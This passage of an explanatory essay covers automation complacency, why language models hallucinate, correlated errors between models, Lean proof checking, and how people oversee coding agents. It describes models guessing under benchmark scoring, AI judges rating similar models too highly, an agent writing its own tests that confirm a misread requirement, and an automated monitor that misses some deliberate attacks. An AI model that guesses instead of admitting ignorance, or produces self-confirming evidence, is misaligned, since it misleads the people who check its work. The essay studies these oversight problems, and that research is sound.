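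In all three studies, students with better number skills were more likely to notice the calculator's wrong answers. In the second and third, putting the problem in words also helped. Some students saw a bare subtraction, while others had to work out a grandmother's age in 1994. An answer of 114 looks ordinary for a subtraction, but few people live that long, so students given the word problem could check the calculator's answer against what they already knew about how long people live.

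Making students wait four seconds for each answer didn't help. The prize in the third study, a $5 gift card for each of 12 students from the top 15% of performers, didn't help either. The 122 students in that study scored higher on the other math questions than students in the earlier studies. But they were not significantly more suspicious of the calculator than students in the second study, who saw the same false answers without a prize. This suggests that lack of effort wasn't the whole problem, though the evidence is weak because the prize was small and LaCour and colleagues compared different groups of students.

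### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) uses an economic model to explain how better advice could lead to worse decisions. Suppose a right decision is worth $10 to a recruiter, and examining an application carefully always gives the right answer but takes $1 worth of effort. If the AI's advice has a 25% chance of being wrong, following it blindly loses $2.50 on average, so the recruiter examines the application. If the chance is only 5%, the average loss is $0.50, so the recruiter follows the advice and is wrong 5% of the time.

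With the better AI, the share of right decisions falls from 100% to 95%, even though nobody in this model is inattentive. The recruiter is still better off, gaining $9.50 on average instead of $9, but the employer may not be.

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the applicants whose math was good enough for a software job. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's math, so each one had a known right answer. Some recruiters had no AI, and the others had one that was right about 75% of the time, 85% of the time or always. The instructions gave the AI's rough accuracy, and recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for their own accuracy.

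The results below cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. They allow for differences between the recruiters in each group.

| AI advice | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 85% | 19 |

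Recruiters with the better AI spent 11 seconds less on each application than those with the weaker one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the weaker AI may have made people work harder rather than the better one making them lazy.

The evidence that their decisions were worse is much weaker. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI had a clearer advantage only on a score that also counted how confident they were, and even that result was borderline. Most of that advantage came from experienced recruiters.

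Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the experiment, that recruiters would have done better on this task by accepting the AI's advice without checking it. Recruiters with the better AI could have been right 85% of the time by accepting all its advice, but they overrode it often enough that they were right only 74% of the time. Recruiters with the perfect AI had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and every rejection was a mistake.

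Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The descriptions of the two imperfect AIs differed in wording as well as in the percentages. One had performed "very well" and the other "well", for example, so it isn't clear what the recruiters were responding to.

### When looking less is reasonable

The Conversation's *Would you notice if your calculator was lying to you?* defends the students in the calculator experiment. They had no reason to distrust a calculator and nothing to lose if it was wrong, and nobody has time to question every tool. If a calculator made one error in a million calculations and repeating a calculation took five seconds, a student would need nearly 1,400 hours to find one error.

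But the answer also depends on what the student types, and people mistype far more often than calculators fail, so the calculator's record doesn't justify trusting the answer. Asking whether a grandmother could be 114 takes a second and can catch either kind of error.

A similar objection applies to claims of complacency in the flight simulator. Suppose a warning lasts ten seconds and a pilot glances at the gauges every 30 seconds. The pilot will miss about two warnings in three, but looking more often could be a mistake if the steering needs more attention. A missed warning shows complacency only if the pilot should have been looking more often, which depends on how much harm would come from missing a warning and how much from neglecting the steering.

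Both explanations seem to be partly right. How much people look depends on what else they have to do and how good they think the machine is, which is consistent with saving effort. But people also miss things while they are looking, press the wrong key, and stop paying attention without deciding to. Employers who raise the stakes may therefore get more checking but still see these lapses.

### Planted threats and other remedies

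Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the rare-target effect, and most have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including making people wait before answering, showing them half the picture at a time, and using an eye tracker to point out places they hadn't looked. Having two people search has given mixed results.

The effect disappeared when experimenters asked people to pick the item that looked most like the target, instead of asking whether there was one. At an airport, though, screeners following this instruction would flag something in every bag. When people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target, the effect returned.

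According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, and only one helped people detect more rare targets. That remedy, inserting bursts of pictures in which targets were common and telling people whether they had been right, also increased false alarms.

Many countries require airports to do something similar. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. In the US, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that hadn't, and screeners said it made the work more engaging.

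Their own four experiments suggest that planting targets helps people detect the kind that is planted, but may not help them detect other kinds. People searched for rare letters while the researchers slipped in extra displays that always contained one. In one experiment with 81 students, most of the planted displays contained the same letter. Detection of that letter in the real displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. In another experiment, detection of a letter that the researchers never planted did not improve.

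Planting targets worked even when people got no feedback, so it probably helps by making targets seem more common. In the eye-tracking experiment, it also drew people's eyes toward shapes like the planted letter. A screener who keeps seeing planted guns may get better at finding guns, but not at finding a bomb that doesn't resemble anything in the test images.

It also takes many planted targets to make rare ones seem common. In the first of these experiments, the researchers added 50 targets to a set of 250 displays that already contained 25 targets. In breast cancer screening, only three or four women in 1,000 have cancer. To raise the share of scans showing cancer to even 10%, a clinic would have to add about 107 test scans for every 1,000 real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not help screeners find more cancers than having two people screen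 each case did.

Planted errors can still help measure how many errors checkers catch. If an office plants 50 wrong payslips and its checkers find 35, they catch about 70% of errors of that kind. But if all 50 contain mistyped hours, the office learns nothing about how many false timesheets get through.

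## How AI errors differ from mechanical ones

A chatbot can give a false answer even when its hardware works and nobody has mistyped anything. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from 2002, but Kalai had finished his dissertation in 2001 under a different title. DeepSeek and Llama gave other false titles, dated 2005 and 2007. None of the three searched the web.

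This is a semantic error. ChatGPT's answer reads like a real dissertation title, and nothing about it looks out of place.

### Why older checks would pass it

A parity check wouldn't catch an AI writing "2002" when the correct answer is "2001". The computer generates matching parity bits for either number, and no bit flipped after that.

A check digit has the same limitation. Luhn's method turns the true year, 2001, into 20016 and the false one, 2002, into 20024, and both pass the test. The digit can reveal a wrong year only if someone first calculated it from the right one.

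Asking a chatbot the same question again is a better check for errors when the second run makes new random choices. Chatbots usually pick each word partly at random from the likely ones, and if the second run repeats the same choices, working hardware should produce the same false answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave July 3, June 15 and January 1. Because the dates differ, even someone who didn't know that the birthday is in autumn could see that at least two were wrong.

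Some AI errors persist from run to run. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, one model answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, though the right answer is 1. If a model only answers 2 or 3, two runs will agree on a wrong number at least half the time.

To be sure about the dissertation, someone has to look it up in a source that doesn't depend on the model, such as a library catalogue.

### Why models guess

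A language model is first trained on a huge collection of text, in a stage called *pretraining*. It learns which statements are likely, so that it can produce similar text. This works well for spelling, which follows patterns, but not for birthdays, because one person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's.

Kalai and colleagues connect producing statements with the simpler task of judging them. In the judging task, half the test statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as a judge if it accepts the statements to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. They prove that

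error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. δ measures the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their true total probability.

Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, so the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the model rejects them all, including the true one, and is wrong about half of the test statements. With V = 1 and δ = 0, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 363/364. A model that picks a date at random will be wrong 364 times in 365, which is very close to the minimum.

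The number of facts that appear only once in a model's training text helps estimate how many facts the text leaves out. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species just once can expect to see more new ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been pretrained to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays.

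This holds even if everything in the training text is true. A model could avoid false answers by always saying "I don't know", but pretraining doesn't produce such a model because its output would be nothing like the text it learned from. Missing information doesn't explain every error either. The letters of DEEPSEEK were in the question, and Kalai and colleagues attribute mistakes like that to models that are badly suited to the task.

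Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce false answers. They could teach it to admit when it doesn't know, but most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. If the benchmark deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average, and guessing would raise the model's score on average only when its chance of being right was above 50%.

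Researchers call these false answers *hallucinations* and have written tests for them. Kalai and colleagues think such tests won't be enough while the main benchmarks still reward guessing, so they want to change how those benchmarks are scored.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with questions about business, law, health, science and other subjects. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

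wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator is every question the model failed to answer correctly. Right answers don't count at all.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest of the recent rates, at 59%, and GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). When Astra didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and otherwise declined or gave a partial answer, so the rate is not the share of all its answers that were false.

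Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports much lower rates for two Google models. The table compares these models with two from Anthropic. Some of the Claude figures are derived from the test's net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2 |
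| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65% | 50% | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | About 57% | 12 |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because there are fewer questions it can't answer. The last column is the closer match to p in the cost rule, but it gives p only for this test, from which Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that had become too easy. It doesn't show how often the same models make mistakes when they summarize a contract.

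The differences between models support Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring. Argon knew the fewest answers of the four models but guessed the least, so lack of knowledge can't fully explain the guessing. Settings also matter, as Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a version of its overall index that gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and not hallucinating a weight of 5%. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and declines the rest. If it starts guessing at the rest and gets a quarter of them right, its accuracy rises to 70%, which adds one point to its index score. But its hallucination rate rises from zero to 100%, which lowers the score by five points. Guessing on this test therefore lowers the overall score, assuming that the index simply subtracts the hallucination rate from 100. A developer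 can still make up the loss elsewhere. Astra lost about three points by guessing and came second.

### Asking a second model

Asking a second model to check an answer catches fewer errors when the two models tend to be wrong on the same items. If each model errs on 1% of items and the second errs on half of those the first gets wrong, both err on 1 item in 200, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent.

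Two of Maskelyne's human computers made correlated errors because they copied from each other. Models from different companies can make correlated errors without copying, because they may have learned from much of the same text.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

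| Source of the answers | Number of models | Same wrong answer if they chose at random | Same wrong answer in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 33% | 60% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 13% | 42% |

The 60% is the chance that the two models' answers match when both are wrong, not the chance that the second model errs when the first does. Comparing their answers would therefore miss 60% of double errors. In the example where both models err together once in 200 questions, they would agree on a wrong answer about once in 330. If their errors were independent and they chose among three wrong options at random, they would agree on a wrong answer once in 30,000.

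Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did models of similar size. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, picked the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after allowing for these factors, possibly because better models no longer make careless mistakes and their remaining errors are on questions where one wrong option is especially plausible. Knight and Leveson suggested something similar about their 27 programs. Another possibility is that some of the official answers are wrong, so two good models would both be marked wrong for giving the right answer.

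Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that errors became more similar as models improved. They built on a measure that asks how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If they actually match on 90%, the measure is

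(90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82) = 0.44

At that level, the two models are wrong together on 5% of questions, so the second is wrong on half the questions the first gets wrong. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probabilities the models gave each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' answers were right. The judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%.

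Kim and colleagues found that AI models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. A judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, and it also marks down a better model for correct answers that the judge itself would have got wrong.

Both studies tested models that are now old, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Newer models may be more similar to each other or less so, and their errors in longer tasks could follow a different pattern.

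### When AI reviewers help

Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more when their initial mistakes differed from those of the weaker models. The study tested training rather than review, but it suggests choosing a reviewer whose errors differ from those of the model under review.

A reviewer is also more useful when it points to a specific error that someone can confirm. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). If an AI says that a step on page 312 is wrong, a mathematician can read that page to check, but confirming an AI's claim that the whole proof is correct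 would mean checking all of it.

De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have also been very effective at finding security flaws in software, including proof-checking software. An engineer can usually confirm such a flaw by running an example that triggers it, so it doesn't matter much whether the agent shares other misunderstandings with the programmers.

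### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians can turn some errors of meaning into errors that a machine will catch by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. A program called the *kernel* checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, however convincing the proof looks to a reader. An AI can therefore produce any number of bad proofs before it produces a good one.

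On the day Vakil posted Masullo's draft, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres reports that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages a day, one person would need 68 years to read them.

A week earlier, in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions people should ask when someone says a proof "is checked in Lean". The next table gives people's answers for Alpöge's proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

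| Question | What people did |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement say what mathematicians mean? | Used a statement that experts had vetted in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two separate tools compared the theorem in the code with the one in Mathlib |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Ran several kernels, written in different programming languages |

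Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and a second kernel found no errors. He also listed the axioms behind the proof. This matters because anyone can declare a convenient claim to be an axiom, and the kernel will accept whatever follows from it. Alpöge's proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

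These checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis, as stated in Mathlib, follows from those axioms, but not why it is true. Rubinstein's own guide to the proof was 265 pages in its second draft and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove.

### Someone still has to read the statement

The kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the one that people wanted. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The Xena post gives a version that looks right and that Lean accepts as a statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

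Nobody could prove that version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A statement that is true but says too little is more dangerous, because it can still be proved. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code was only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only that the code compiled could easily have thought it verified the paper's main result.

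*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis the year before Alpöge released the proof. So people who weren't trying to get this proof accepted had already settled what it had to show.

Some statements are much harder to check. One Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of all the most unusual groups. He thought the strongest evidence for the statement was that the AI company Axiom had proved it. The proof is evidence because a mistake in a definition will often make a theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But a proof can't rule out a mistake that leaves the theorem true.

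The kernel is also software and can have design faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean display a bogus proof of Fermat's theorem as checked. Lean's developers have fixed the bug.

De Moura reports that they have also added four more kernels. Claude wrote one, called con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that its checking method can't accept a contradiction, provided set theory is consistent. A bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche misbehave, so the developers used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same method. Comparing the two kernels would be a poor test of the design they share, but the proof covers that design. Running both kernels protects against a compiler bug, because the same bug is unlikely to occur in both languages.

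Engineers can use the same approach for ordinary software. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how an AI converted zlib, a widely used file-compression program, into Lean and proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original, at every compression level, if the file is smaller than one gigabyte. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, because it doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller. The AI's version also had to pass zlib's test suite.

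In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used tools to translate real-world cryptographic code into Lean. AI systems wrote the proofs, and Lean's kernel checked each one. The kernel rejects invalid proofs, but a mistake in the translation or the specification could still go undetected.

### Choosing between research proposals

No kernel can test whether a research project is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could predict experts' preferences between pairs of AI safety research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Chance would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimated that another human researcher would agree with the experts 77% of the time.

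The experts' preferences were hard to establish. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each set separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed on only about 53% of comparisons. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used the revised scores and kept only those the researchers were highly confident in, and to 77% when they also dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than two points out of five. The test therefore covers cases where experts see a clear difference, and most everyday choices between proposals are probably harder.

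Some of the disagreements had a simple cause, such as one researcher misreading a proposal. Others were about whether a technique would work. Running the project might settle that, but it could take months, and nobody would learn how the rejected proposal would have turned out.

Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal stuck to it. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with the human researchers. But even a perfect score would show only that a model could predict what experts prefer, and the experts may be wrong.

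AI systems do better at research when they can measure their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery. Public benchmarks already existed for each kind, so the agents could try an idea and see whether the score improved. Their best methods reduced all ten significantly. As with a Lean theorem, someone still has to confirm that the benchmark measures what people care about.

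### Older software had errors of meaning too

Older computers also made errors that were not mechanical, so the contrast with AI is easy to exaggerate. When Horizon recorded £32,000 at a branch that had received £8,000, every bit could have been correct. The Therac-25's screen showed the right treatment while the beam was at the wrong strength. Both were design faults, and parity checks would miss them just as they miss an AI-generated false dissertation title.

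Once found, a design fault is usually easier to fix than a language model's error. Intel could correct the missing entries in the Pentium's division table, and every new chip would then divide correctly. A language model's false title for Kalai's dissertation isn't stored in a line of code that developers could correct. They can train the model to give the right title, but that may not help with the next person's dissertation. Testing a model is also less conclusive, because it can answer the same question differently the next time.

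In one respect, an AI's guessing is like a design fault in a machine. If training rewards a guess over "I don't know", that one flaw produces false answers about birthdays, court cases and drug doses, and changing the reward could reduce them all.

Older programs also had mistakes in their requirements, which Leveson and Turner blamed for most computer-related accidents. A program can meet faulty requirements and still do harm, just as a Lean proof can be valid but prove the wrong theorem.

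## How much people check AI, 2023 to 2026

Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, but most of what people ask of AI has no equivalent checker, so people have to check it themselves. A lawyer who gets ten court decisions from a chatbot has to look them up. A programmer who uses an AI *agent*, a system that can take actions as well as write text, has to read the commands it proposes. Evidence on how often people do this comes from surveys, AI companies' usage records, and experiments in which the researchers know that the AI is wrong.

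### What people say they do

*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The 66% could include both people who skipped the evaluation once, for a minor message, and people who never read the contracts an AI drafts.

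For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 office workers and other professionals. People with more confidence in the AI said they did less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own skills said they did more. Trust may have made people careless, but people may also trust AI most on the tasks it does well, and under the cost rule they should check those tasks less.

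Many programmers say they don't fully trust AI-generated code, but they don't always check it. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for its *State of Code Developer Survey* (2026). It found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

None of these surveys compared people's answers with the AI's actual work, so they can't show how much of the unchecked output was wrong.

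### When the experimenter knows the AI is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking, Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. A typical puzzle of this kind asks how long 100 printers take to print 100 posters if three printers take three minutes to print three posters. Many people answer 100 minutes, but the right answer is three. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

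People given a chatbot consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without one when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. They accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, so their own judgment made them only 13 points less likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one.

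Accepting the answers could still be sensible. If the two effects did not depend on the chatbot's overall accuracy, access to it would help on average whenever it was right more than 37.5% of the time, because 0.375 × 25 equals 0.625 × 15. Collins made a similar argument about the recruiters who overrode good advice.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) used a model that was almost always wrong, so this defense doesn't apply. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and let people answer "I don't know". In one of their five experiments, 812 people also rated their confidence. Some earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

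| | "I don't know" | Right answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| AI available | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 38 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 74 |

Even with money at stake, the people with AI nearly always answered and were usually wrong, so on average they lost money they could have kept by saying "I don't know". The payments did make them somewhat more careful, as they asked for the AI's advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4.

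In the last experiment, people saw the advice without asking for it, as they do at the top of many search results. With no money at stake, "I don't know" fell from 35% of answers to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues had chosen the questions and the model to produce errors, and several newer models got most of the questions right. The experiments therefore measure how people treat wrong answers, not how often they encounter them.

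People rely less on an AI after they learn that it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer.

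In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model persuaded 95% of the students it had always advised correctly, 80% of those it had advised correctly half the time, and 61% of those it had always misled. The students had been unsure about the last question, so about 40% would have switched by chance. Students who had been misled were therefore harder to persuade, but even after four wrong answers in a row, the model persuaded them more often than chance would explain.

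Students who didn't see the correct answers learned almost nothing about the model's reliability. Across the experiments, a model that was always wrong persuaded people 21% of the time when they got feedback and 48% when they didn't. Without feedback, a model that was always right persuaded people 38% of the time, no more often than the one that was always wrong. Trust tended to start high and fall when people saw errors.

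Shaw and Nave also tested feedback and payment together in their third experiment, with 450 people. Half received 20 cents for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the others, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback, but payment alone had a modest effect on the film questions, so feedback may have mattered more.

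Outside a laboratory, people often get feedback too late or not at all. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask AI about things they don't already know. Someone who follows bad career advice may never find out it was bad, and someone who doesn't get a job can't easily tell whether the AI's version of the application was the reason.

### From approving commands to approving plans

Programmers who use agents get feedback, because bad code often fails. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked permission for each action by default, though users could turn this off.

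Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the user. Anthropic concludes that people moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong.

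That is plausible, but part of the increase may have a simpler cause. Someone who must approve each command can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt it. Many interruptions also had little to do with checking. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction, 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help.

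The comparison is also between different people. It covers only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let Claude run. Few studies of AI use follow the same people long enough to show whether their habits change.

Some relaxation was probably justified. Anthropic's own staff stepped in 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Mistakes can also be easy to undo. In a sample of about a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But L in the cost rule could be thousands of times higher for those actions than for the rest.

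People seem to check plans more carefully than commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to run a command or take another action, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't reading the requests, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%.

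Spending more effort on plans makes sense because a mistake in a plan can spoil every step that follows. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also finds that, in about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

Experts delegated more to Claude than novices did, but were not less careful. A message from an expert led Claude to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, experts had a confirmed success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. However, Claude made these ratings from the transcripts, and it judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify and how often they corrected it. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code or whether it worked.

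### One dangerous command

To test whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

About 17% of testers refused the dangerous command early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. This resembles both Mackworth's vigilance decline and the rare-target effect, since the testers had approved dozens of harmless commands before the dangerous one appeared.

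Anthropic gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which a second AI program reads each action and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the blocked commands included 800 that people had approved, and that people caught only six that auto mode had allowed.

| | Tester refused it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
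| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They caught six, so the errors were correlated, and adding the human check to auto mode would have increased the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In a separate test, auto mode still missed 7% of deliberate attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after improvements.

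Even so, other people who build these tools share this view of approval requests. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes a similar system at Cursor, a rival coding tool. Gomes and McPeak, who wrote it, say that people stop reading carefully after enough requests. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that Anthropic's staff told him almost everyone there used auto mode. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most of its plans from August 14, 2026, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

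People may have lost little by giving up these approvals, because the approvals caught so few errors. Whether people now oversee agents in another way depends on what they look at instead. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes programmers who no longer read each change but ask the agent for evidence, such as passing tests and screenshots.

This saves time, but the evidence is weak if the agent produced all of it. Suppose a shop owner wants a discount for customers over 65, and the agent takes this to include people who are exactly 65. It writes the program that way, then writes a test in which a 65-year-old gets the discount. The program passes, and the owner would notice the mistake only by reading the test or trying their own example.

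### False citations in court

Lawyers have always had to make sure that the decisions they cite exist. In 2023, two lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers produced copies of the opinions, but these had also come from ChatGPT, so they were not independent evidence that the decisions existed. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

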